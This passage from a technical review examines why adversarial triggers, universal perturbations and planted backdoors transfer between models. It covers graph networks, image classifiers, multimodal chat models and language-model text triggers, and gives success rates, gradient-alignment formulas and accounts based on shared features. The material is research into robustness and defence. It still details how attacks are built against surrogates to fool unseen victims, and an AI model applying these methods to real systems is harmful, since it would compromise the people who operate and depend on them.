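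Tao and colleagues also tested the closed-form fake nodes from the 2020 work that LGCB resembles. When built on a GCN and used against a GAT, these nodes reached 46 per cent on Reddit, about half of G-NIA's rate. On Citeseer, where the attacker can only switch a few words on, they did slightly better than G-NIA, with 39 per cent on GAT and 30 per cent on APPNP. Under that restriction, the simple linear method again transfers as well as a more elaborate one.

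These figures probably overstate how often an optimised trigger would work. G-NIA makes a new node for each attack, and any wrong label counts as a success. A single fixed node that has to produce one particular label would presumably do worse.

### Planted triggers

Planted triggers also often have high success rates across architectures, but each model learned the trigger in training, so these rates don't show whether the models already shared a weakness.

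In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) introduced TRAP, an attack on models that label whole graphs, such as proteins or the call structure of a program. They poisoned about 5 per cent of the training data, using the gradients of a surrogate graph convolutional network (GCN) to choose five links to add or remove in each poisoned graph, and gave these graphs the target label. Averaged over four datasets, the triggers succeeded on 81 per cent of test graphs when the victim was also a GCN, and on 73 per cent when it was one of three other types (GAT, GraphSAGE or the graph isomorphism network). The average for these three was still 71 per cent when the victims' layers were twice as wide as the surrogate's.

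Some of those successes would have happened without a trigger. In one of the four datasets, a collection of molecules that each have one of two labels, the clean models mislabelled 33 to 41 per cent of graphs. With only two labels, any mistake on a graph outside the target class gives it the target label and counts as a success.

In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report higher success rates for DPGBA, which attaches clusters of three fake nodes made to resemble real ones. They built the clusters against a GCN and trained GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT victims on the poisoned graphs. Averaged over four graphs, the success rate was between 94 and 96 per cent for each type, so changing the architecture made almost no difference. Clusters with random contents, planted in the same number of nodes, stayed below 50 per cent everywhere and failed completely on a graph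 of Flickr images. Optimising a planted trigger therefore clearly helps, even though the victim is trained on it.

Changing how the victim model is trained reduces attack success far more than changing its architecture does. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) tested DPGBA and two older attacks on PubMed. All three succeeded on 88 to 93 per cent of nodes when the victim was a GAT trained on labels in the usual way, but on only 20 to 38 per cent when it was a fixed pre-trained network with a small tuned addition, called a prompt.

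Liu and Li's own attack, CP-GBA, optimises its clusters together with such prompts. Its average success rate over three ways of training was 92 to 96 per cent, depending on the graph. But on Cora, the prompt-tuned victims labelled only about a third of clean papers correctly, and models that weak may be easy to mislead. In the same experiments, two older attacks scored 100 per cent on PubMed against victims whose accuracy had dropped to 20 per cent. Those victims had probably given nearly every paper the target label, with or without a trigger.

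### Transfer between image classifiers

The first universal perturbations transferred between models to some extent. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each of their six patterns on the other five networks. The patterns changed between 39 and 74 per cent of labels, compared with 78 to 94 per cent on the networks they came from. Any change of label counted as a success. The highest transfer rates were between closely related designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The following year, Brown and colleagues built an adversarial patch, a sticker, on four networks and found that it still worked on a fifth.

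By 2025, attackers could also choose which label the classifier would output. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) built targeted patterns on CLIP and used them on ordinary image classifiers. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-100 for five target labels and five victim architectures.

| Target label | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ShuffleNet | RepVGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95% | 91% | 96% | 85% | 95% |
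| Tiger | 87% | 81% | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| Motorcycle | 82% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 89% |
| Cup | 65% | 76% | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| Road | 15% | 27% | 16% | 21% | 26% |

As on BlogCatalog, the success rate depends far more on the target label than on the model. Averaged over the five labels, the rates for the architectures all lie between 67 and 74 per cent, whereas the average rates for the labels range from 21 per cent for road to 92 per cent for bicycle. The proposed explanation for the labels with low rates is that classifiers recognise them by colours or broad, smooth patterns, which are hard for a perturbation to imitate.

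Patterns built on some CLIP models also work on others. *X-Transfer Attacks* reports an average success rate of 69 per cent over eight classification tasks, with 98 per cent on CIFAR-100 but only 47 per cent on STL, another small set of photographs. These patterns were optimised on ImageNet pictures, and using MSCOCO photographs instead lowered the average only to 65 per cent. The choice of surrogate models affected transfer much more than the choice of pictures.

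Transfer can also fail almost completely, particularly when the attacker wants a specific label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) built targeted perturbations for single images on VGG-16, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and tried them on other architectures. A plain gradient attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on average. Attacking many regions of the image as well as the whole raised this to 10.2 per cent. In another test, which built the perturbations on ResNet-50 with a different loss, the same change raised the average from 26 to 36 per cent. These rates don't apply directly to triggers, which are fixed patterns rather than perturbations made for one image, but they do show that a large budget doesn't guarantee transfer.

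For the multimodal chat models of 2026, the transfer rate depends heavily on what counts as success. These models reply in sentences rather than with a single label, so researchers have to decide how close a reply must come to the attacker's target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) built image perturbations on three CLIP models and tested them on a range of multimodal chat models. Success rates fell steadily as the criterion became stricter, and for many models they were close to zero at the strictest settings.

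Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested text triggers on 13 open language models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that these also transfer inconsistently, sometimes failing even between two sizes of the same model.

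## Aligned gradients: the geometric explanation of transfer

A trigger built on one model (the surrogate) works on another (the victim) if both respond similarly to the same change in the input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a formula that estimates the harm to the victim from how strongly it responds to input changes and how closely its gradient aligns with the surrogate's. The formula treats both models as linear, which suits graph networks better than deep image classifiers.

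### The effect of a change on the victim

Write $\hat g$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $g$ for the victim's. If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\Delta J \approx \delta^\top g$$

which is each entry's change times the victim's gradient for that entry, added up. An attacker who can't read $g$ has to choose $\delta$ from $\hat g$ instead. Suppose the budget limits the length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$. The surrogate's loss then rises most if the attacker moves straight along its gradient, so $\delta = \epsilon \, \hat g / \|\hat g\|$. Putting this into the first formula gives

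$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon \, \|g\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the attacker's change actually helps the victim.

An attacker with the victim's weights could move along $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this white-box increase in loss that a transferred attack achieves. The success rate can fall by proportionally more or less than the loss increase does.

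The size of the victim's gradient, $\|g\|$, does not depend on the surrogate, so a victim with large gradients is easier to attack whether the trigger is optimised using any surrogate or the victim's own weights.

Other budgets change the formula slightly. If the budget limits each entry separately, the best change on the surrogate is the FGSM step. If it limits the total change, the attacker should change the entries with the largest gradients, which is how GB-FGSM picks words. Transfer then depends mainly on how similar the two models' gradients are for those words.

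Demontis and colleagues added one more factor, which they argued for instead of deriving it from the linear formula. Suppose we train the surrogate again on a fresh sample of similar data. If its loss at the attacked input changes a lot, the attacker has probably found a weakness of that particular surrogate. They measured this as the variance of the surrogate's loss over training sets $D$:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat J^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat J\,\big]^2$$

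The analysis so far concerns a change made for one input. A trigger is the same for every input, so its effect averaged over inputs is $\delta^\top$ times the victim's average gradient. For the trigger to transfer, that average must align with the surrogate's average gradient. We infer this from the formula, since Demontis and colleagues did not test triggers.

### One trigger and two victims

In the earlier example with six words, surrogate A's best two-word trigger consisted of words 1 and 2. Here are A's scores again with those of two possible victims:

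| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Victim B | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Victim C | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each row is the gradient of that model's margin, apart from the fake paper's weight. To get the cosine for A and B, we multiply their scores word by word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two rows:

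$$\cos\varphi = \frac{13.48}{4.06 \times 4.13} \approx 0.81$$

As before, the fake paper has a weight of 0.2 and the target label trails by 0.6. A's trigger shifts B's margin by

$$0.2 \times (2.4 + 1.8) = 0.84$$

which is enough to flip the label. B's own best trigger is words 1 and 6, which would shift the margin by 0.96. The black-box attacker misses word 6 because A gives it a score of only 0.1. Even so, the trigger keeps 88 per cent of the white-box effect. This is more than the cosine suggests because, with a budget of two words, the scores of the other four don't count.

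The missing 0.12 matters only for papers where the target label trails by between 0.84 and 0.96. The black-box attacker does almost as well as the white-box one if few papers fall in that range, but succeeds much less often if many do. Attacks with the same angle can therefore have quite different success rates, and a larger budget can make up for poor alignment by moving more papers past the boundary.

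For A and C, the cosine is about 0.01. A's trigger shifts C's margin by −0.02, so transfer fails. But C is hardly more robust than B, because C's own best trigger, words 3 and 4, would shift its margin by 0.9. Two models trained on the same papers are unlikely to differ this much, since they learn from the same links between words and subjects.

### Tests of the formula

Demontis and colleagues first tested their account on handwritten eights and nines. They trained victim and surrogate models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. They used five kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, and trained each with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated fits.

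Within each kind, the strongly regularised model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. It was also the better surrogate. Both comparisons had p-values below 0.01 for all five kinds, which with ten repetitions means the result went the same way every time. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it.

The angle between the gradients also predicted transfer. When the cosine was higher, the victim's error under black-box attack was closer to its error under white-box attack, as the formula implies. Surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets produced less effective attacks.

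A second experiment, on Android apps, is closer to the fake Cora paper. The classifiers detected malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any. The results followed the same pattern, with p-values of 0.02 or less. But the attacker chose new features for each app, so this experiment did not test a fixed trigger either.

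Gradient size is a useful guide to vulnerability only when comparing models of the same kind. In the digit experiment, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. The advice to use a smooth surrogate doesn't apply to poisoning attacks. When Demontis and colleagues poisoned training data to raise the victim's overall error, the best surrogates were usually those regularised about as much as the victim.

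### Why the formula suits graph networks

The formula is exact for a GCN without its ReLU, because the gradient for each word stays the same as more words are added to the fake paper. A real GCN has a ReLU, but LGCB's white-box results suggest that ignoring it when choosing words does little harm.

Averaging gradients over papers, as GB-FGSM does, probably also helps transfer. It tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that are specific to one paper, such as those that depend on which ReLUs its neighbourhood activates and which rival label scores highest.

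Averaging over papers cannot remove the surrogate model's peculiarities, because they appear in the gradient for every paper. To remove them, the attacker has to average over models, as Brown and colleagues did with their sticker.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation directly for GB-FGSM. Chen and colleagues measured success rates but not the angle between two GCNs' gradients. Testing it would take little compute, since LGCB reduces each model to one list of word scores per target label. If alignment explains transfer, triggers should transfer best for the labels whose lists agree most between surrogate and victim. On BlogCatalog, for example, the cosine between the two models' lists should be higher for label 4 than for label 2.

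### Overfitting to the surrogate

Most attacks compute a gradient, change the input a little, and repeat. Two models' gradients may be aligned at the clean input but diverge further along the path. A long search can then exploit details of the surrogate that the victim does not share.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that the gradients of surrogate and victim diverged further with each step after the first few steps of an attack, in ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. They traced the divergence to differences in which ReLUs were active and in the probabilities each model gave to the labels. Transfer improved markedly when they used either the victim's active ReLUs or its label probabilities to compute the surrogate's gradient.

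They suggest that the drift reinforces itself. Because the attacker optimises on the surrogate, the surrogate's predictions soon become worse than the victim's. This difference in probabilities makes the gradients differ more, so the next step is fitted even more closely to the surrogate.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a similar process in attacks on multimodal chat models. Other models share only part of the surrogate's gradient, but repeated sign steps accumulate both the shared and unshared parts. Earlier work had found the unshared part mostly in fine detail, so the paper proposes filtering the gradient by frequency. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* adds that a perturbation can still overfit where the surrogate's loss looks flat, and recommends also checking how the gradient changes nearby.

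If overfitting were a serious problem for graph triggers, those found by more elaborate searches should transfer worse. GB-FGSM and GB-PGD transfer almost equally well, but this is only weak evidence against overfitting, because both methods recompute the gradient many times and so could both overfit.

LGCB is a better comparison because it uses neither the ReLUs nor the probabilities, the two sources of drift that Li and colleagues identified. On BlogCatalog with 200 keywords, it loses 35 percentage points when moved to the victim, against 37 for GB-FGSM. On Cora with 50 words, the losses are 9 and 10 points. So the search accounts for very little of the loss. Most of it must come from differences in how the two models weigh words, which are present from the first step.

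A study of malware detectors seems to show a much larger effect. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM with PGD, which in this case took ten small FGSM steps and trimmed the result to the budget. The surrogate was a small neural network and the victim was a random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees. FGSM did better at all eight budgets, and its highest success rate was 52.9 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for PGD. Alevcan and colleagues concluded that PGD overfits the surrogate.

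Their data are also consistent with other explanations. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD's steps partly cancel, so the PGD changes were 21 per cent shorter on average. We can correct for this by comparing changes of similar length. PGD changes at a budget of 0.10 are about as long as FGSM changes at 0.075, and their success rates are close, at 36 per cent for PGD and 39 per cent for FGSM. PGD changes at 0.20 are about as long as FGSM changes at 0.15, but PGD succeeds 45 per cent of the time and FGSM 53 per cent. Length therefore explains only part of FGSM's advantage.

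A random forest is also an odd victim for a test of this theory, because it has no gradient to line up with. Each tree compares single features with thresholds, which can be very close to common values. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated eights from nines by whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, so raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer. An attack that moves every feature as far as possible may simply cross more thresholds. The study also tested only one pair of models, and the surrogate was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the forest. It provides weak evidence about overfitting in general and little about triggers for graph networks.

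### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

If gradients that change quickly lead to overfitting, an attacker should prefer a smoother surrogate, one whose gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to label perturbed images correctly, is one way to get such a surrogate. Researchers had noticed that a little of this training makes a better surrogate but a lot makes a worse one.

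Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the perturbations used in training get larger, the surrogate becomes smoother, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Its gradients also gradually become less aligned with those of ordinary victims, and this continues after the smoothness levels off. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment when the training perturbations are small, but not when they are large.

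They suspect that alignment suffers because perturbed training images do not look like real data, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the victim. To check, they changed the data in other ways. Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, greatly reduced alignment and ruined transfer. They then tried methods that smooth the model without changing the data. One, a Jacobian penalty, penalises the sensitivity of the scores to the input. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), searches for weights whose loss stays low when they are shifted slightly.

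The table shows how often their perturbations produced the chosen label on other architectures, averaged over four victim models. The perturbation budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 10% |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 28% |
| Jacobian penalty | 78% | 46% |
| SAM | 78% | 25% |
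| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 87% | 52% |
| Strong mixup | 7% | 1% |

The best surrogates combine SAM, which improves alignment most, with the Jacobian penalty, which gives more smoothness. Across all the surrogates, the untargeted success rate correlated with alignment at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77, depending on the victim and budget. Together, alignment and smoothness accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in the success rate.

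These results partly contradict the earlier advice to use the most strongly regularised surrogate. Too much adversarial training makes a surrogate worse even though it becomes smoother. On CIFAR-10, SAM did as well as the Jacobian penalty even though it produced a less smooth model. Demontis and colleagues had compared small models at only two levels of regularisation, so they could easily have missed a peak in between.

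Later work mostly supports the finding about slight robustness. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) found that a very mildly robust ResNet-50 improved targeted transfer in most cases. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates work on a wider range of ImageNet models. It attributes this to the surrogates' reliance on more general object features, which other architectures use too. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates can still transfer well to a close relative, such as from a small vision transformer to a larger one.

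*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to disagree. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking, and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer, with correlations from −0.5 to 0.5. But ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. All ten were also defended, so the comparison leaves out the step from no robustness to a little, where Zhang and colleagues saw the improvement. *RobustBlack* (2024) draws a similar distinction and treats its own results on extremely robust models as a complement to theirs.

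Contrary to a common assumption, how two models were trained can matter more for transfer than whether they share an architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found weak transfer between a robust and an ordinary model of the same architecture, and stronger transfer between robust models of different architectures. This fits the measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which models trained with adversarial examples or input penalties aligned especially well with one another. The best surrogate therefore depends on the victim's training, and an attacker who expects a hardened victim may do better with a hardened surrogate.

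### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The formula ignores the curvature of the victim's loss. Adding the next term of the approximation gives

$$\Delta J \approx \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the input moves. The first term grows in proportion to the size of the change and the second with its square, so curvature takes over as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues' correlations show the shift. For attacks on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 4 to 16 lowered the correlation between alignment and success from 0.92 to 0.82, and raised that for smoothness from 0.61 to 0.77.

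The cosines in deep image networks are also small. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of only 0.14 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16, yet perturbations built on the first changed the second's label 71 per cent of the time at a budget of 8. Two random directions in an image of 3,072 values typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.14 is not chance. The white-box attack probably pushes images so far past the boundary that a fraction of its effect is often enough to change the second model's label. When the attacker wanted a particular label, the rate dropped to 33 per cent. SAM with the Jacobian penalty raised the cosine to 0.22 and the targeted rate to 78 per cent. The cosine therefore ranks surrogates fairly well, but we can't use it alone to predict a success rate.

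Black-box attacks sometimes beat white-box ones, which should be impossible under the formula. Some of Demontis and colleagues' poisoning attacks did more damage when optimised on a surrogate than on the victim itself, probably because the smoother surrogate kept the search from getting stuck. Asymmetric transfer is also hard to explain with the formula. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so transfer either way should keep the same share of the white-box effect. If perturbations transfer much more easily from a vision transformer to Inception-v3 than in reverse, differences in gradient size or margins may explain it, but so may curvature.

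Finally, a large enough change can fool a model without any alignment. Wang and colleagues point out that a perturbation with a budget of 16, a common choice in transfer studies, may damage the picture so badly that many models misclassify it for unrelated reasons. They recommend testing with a budget of 4, or requiring a particular label, which general damage is much less likely to produce.

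## Features that models share because they share data

Two GCNs that start from different random weights seem to end up relying on many of the same words. Gradient alignment measures this agreement but doesn't explain it. In a second account of transfer, the agreement comes from the training data. Models trained on similar data learn the same predictive patterns, including some that a small change to the input can fake. On this account, a trigger contains such patterns in concentrated form, and it works on any model that relies on them.

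### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this account its usual form. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a photograph looks. Take two labels, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and shift each feature so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label:

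$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta} \; y \, f(x + \delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the right label on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can change the inputs slightly so that, on average, it points to the wrong one. Suppose that along some fine texture, pixels are 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. Added up over thousands of pixels, this difference could separate the two classes well, although nobody would see it. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it strengthens a network's response to the texture as readily as to ears.

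To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. For each photograph, they picked a new label, computed a small perturbation that made a trained network predict that label, and stored the perturbed photograph with the new label. For example, an image that still looked like a cat might be labelled as a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

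| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every cat in the training set has the label "dog", a network that learns to recognise cats by sight will label clean cats as dogs and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. A score of 43.7 per cent means that the network learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of dogs.

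The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because a perturbation towards "dog" may add a faint trace of features that people also use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the model's 88 per cent accuracy. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a broader objection by training a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong. The network still did well on the original test set, so the relabelling experiment may be one case of a general effect in which a new model learns from an old model's errors.

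Ilyas and colleagues linked their result to transfer by training five architectures on the images they had made with a ResNet-50 and given fixed wrong labels. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 also fooled the architectures that learned most from these images most often. We'd expect this if learning from the images and being fooled by the perturbations both depend on sharing the ResNet-50's fragile features, though five architectures are a small sample.

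### How well the account fits triggers

The relabelling experiment used a separate perturbation for each image. The evidence is more mixed for a pattern that has to work on many images.

Zhang and colleagues (2020), who built triggers from unrelated pictures, tested whether the picture or the pattern controls the output. They gave VGG-19 a picture, a pattern, and their sum, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes each time. They measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. As a check, they did the same with 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96 per cent of those pairs it was the photograph whose scores correlated more closely with the sum's.

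With a trigger for the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated closely with those for the pattern and had almost no correlation with those for the picture. Random noise had a much weaker effect. When its standard deviation was a tenth of the pixel range, the scores for the noisy picture still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean one. For a perturbation made for a single picture, the perturbation's own scores had little correlation with those for the sum, so it seems to form features only in combination with its picture. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a trigger contains features of its own.

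A trigger can control one network's output without containing features that other networks use. The sea lion triggers made the networks they came from label 50 to 83 per cent of pictures "sea lion". The rate was 45 per cent when triggers from VGG-19 were tested on VGG-16, 14 per cent in the opposite direction, and below 2 per cent for every other pair. All five networks classify ImageNet pictures, so shared data did not guarantee that they would recognise sea lions by the same features. The triggers did change 35 to 60 per cent of labels on unrelated architectures, but rarely to "sea lion".

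In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with universal patterns on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The new network reached 23.2 per cent accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 74.5 per cent when each picture had its own perturbation. Accuracy also fell as the patterns became more universal, from 57 per cent when each pattern was optimised over eight pictures to 34 per cent with 16 and 19 per cent with 256.

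Part of this drop may come from the experiment's design. Attackers also plant triggers by putting the same pattern on many images and giving them all one label, so the new network may have learned to detect the exact patterns. But a direct test of transfer, which avoids this problem, gave a similar result. On a second ResNet-18 and on a VGG-16, universal patterns produced the target label less often than single-image perturbations did, for every class.

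Yet the patterns are clearly related to their target classes. When enlarged, they show recognisable bird and cat heads, and when Park and colleagues tested small pieces separately, the pieces that looked most like the target worked best. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation (2017)* describes a similar resemblance in attacks on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, where the trigger's local structure looks like the scene the attacker wants the network to output.

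A trigger can probably use only the few features that are strong enough to override almost any picture, whereas a perturbation made for one picture can use any features that suit that picture. The trigger may therefore contain strong features, but only a narrow range of them. If another model gives those features less weight, the pattern has little else that would fool it.

### Natural backdoors

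If triggers come from ordinary data, they should exist in models that nobody has attacked. Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for them in 56 models trained on clean data, mostly image classifiers and text models downloaded from the internet (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). They call these triggers "natural backdoors", but they are optimised triggers in this report's terms.

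Tao and colleagues took known types of planted trigger, such as patches, faint overlays and colour filters, and searched for a version of each that worked on an unpoisoned model. The search lowered the model's loss for the target label while penalising triggers that approached a size limit. On image models, the search needed only 100 to 300 pictures for most trigger types. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type.

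Every one of the 56 models had at least one natural backdoor, and the search found 315 in total. The total depends on how many types of backdoor the search covered, so the share of models affected is a better measure of how common the weakness is. One patch covered 0.9 per cent of a picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and made an ImageNet VGG-16 give the target label to 94 per cent of 50,000 test pictures. The planted patch used for comparison was five times as large.

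Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches succeeded on 88 per cent of images on average, and blended overlays on 86 per cent. These averages use the highest rate among five or six target labels for each model, so a typical label would do worse. Success with some types of trigger is also little evidence of hidden features. For example, replacing half of a picture with half of another worked almost every time, as one would expect. Warping the picture succeeded only 31 per cent of the time.

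The text models were just as easy to fool. Each of the 14 had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. For one model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed its rating of 90 per cent of test reviews from positive to negative. The word isn't negative in itself, so the model had presumably learned to associate it with negative reviews during training.

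Tao and colleagues tested whether shared training data explained the transfer by building triggers on three CIFAR-10 models at once and trying them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of images. The weakest type still succeeded on about half the images on three of the models. Changing the architecture or the training procedure made less difference, and they named the dataset as the main cause. The transfer test alone can't establish this, because it didn't include models trained on other data for comparison.

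Some "natural backdoors" are planted rather than optimised. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for everyday objects, such as jeans or a pencil, that already appear in many training photographs. These objects become triggers only after someone relabels the photographs.

### Words that mark a subject

The features are easier to inspect in a citation graph such as Cora. One of its seven subjects is genetic algorithms, and a word like "chromosome" would be strong evidence for that subject. According to Chen and colleagues, each column of the GCN's collapsed weight table picks out the words that correlate with one label. LGCB builds its trigger from the words that most favour the target label, so two models that learn the same correlations should yield much the same trigger words.

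A human reader would also treat a word of this kind as evidence, unlike a faint texture. The word is easy to fake because the GCN averages over neighbours. The fragile feature is therefore the amount of "chromosome" in the neighbourhood average, rather than whether the word appears in the paper.

This could explain why transfer varies so much between labels, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how features correlate with labels. If a subject has many distinctive words, any reasonable sample of papers will reveal them. If it has few, each model will fill the rest of its list with words that happen to be common in its own training sample, and those words will have little effect on another model.

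The comparison of word lists that would test gradient alignment can test this too. Take the top $q$ words for a target label from two separately trained models, call the two sets $T_A$ and $T_B$, and compute the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{q}$$

Two random lists of 100 words from Cora's vocabulary of 1,433 would overlap by about 7 per cent. But counting words can understate how well a trigger will transfer. In the earlier example with six words, surrogate A and victim B shared only one of their two best words, yet A's trigger kept most of its effect because B also gave the other word a high score. It is better to weight each word by the victim's score for it, $r_i^B$:

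$$\text{weighted overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_A} r_i^B}{\sum_{i \in T_B} r_i^B}$$

Like the cosine, this number should be highest for the labels whose triggers transfer best.

High overlap would not prove that the words come from the data. An attacker could test that without a surrogate by counting how often each word occurs in papers on the target subject and in other papers, then filling the fake paper with the words whose frequencies differ most. If this trigger worked nearly as well as LGCB's, correlations in the data would be enough to explain why LGCB's works. Chen and colleagues report success rates but neither test, and nobody seems to have published either one for graph triggers.

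### Artefacts of a single model

The rival view is that some adversarial directions are accidents of one model's weights and correspond to nothing in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to find them. The attack changes an image so that one network, $f$, gives it the target label $t$, while ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different starting weights, keep giving it the true label $y$. In symbols, it lowers

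$$J(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} J(f_i, x, y)$$

On CIFAR-10, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time but produced the target label on a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary perturbations with the same budget transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations with fixed wrong labels reached 23.7 per cent accuracy on clean images. With the new perturbations, accuracy was only 2.5 per cent, because the network had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible objects.

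Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates the two classes, and a simple classifier that uses it can withstand very large changes. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the label noise.

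In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such artefacts exist and pointed out that they had never claimed otherwise. They also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer, because once perturbations were made not to transfer, a new network could no longer learn anything from them.

For triggers, it matters how often an attack relies on artefacts when the attacker isn't looking for them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They scored each successful perturbation by how much it changed the combined output of four networks that differed from the attacked one only in their starting weights. A score of 1 means the change was as large as that between two clean images from the two classes, and a score near 0 marks an artefact. The table gives the share of successful perturbations that scored below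 0.1, for ordinary networks and for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

| Largest pixel change (0–255 scale) | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Artefacts are common among the smallest perturbations but almost absent at a size of 8, a common limit in transfer studies. Triggers probably depend on them even less, since a blind spot next to one image is unlikely to lie next to thousands of others. But the four comparison networks had the same architecture and training as the attacked network, so a quirk common to all ResNet-50s would count as a feature of the data in this test. That may be why so few artefacts turn up even though the sea lion triggers failed to transfer between architectures.

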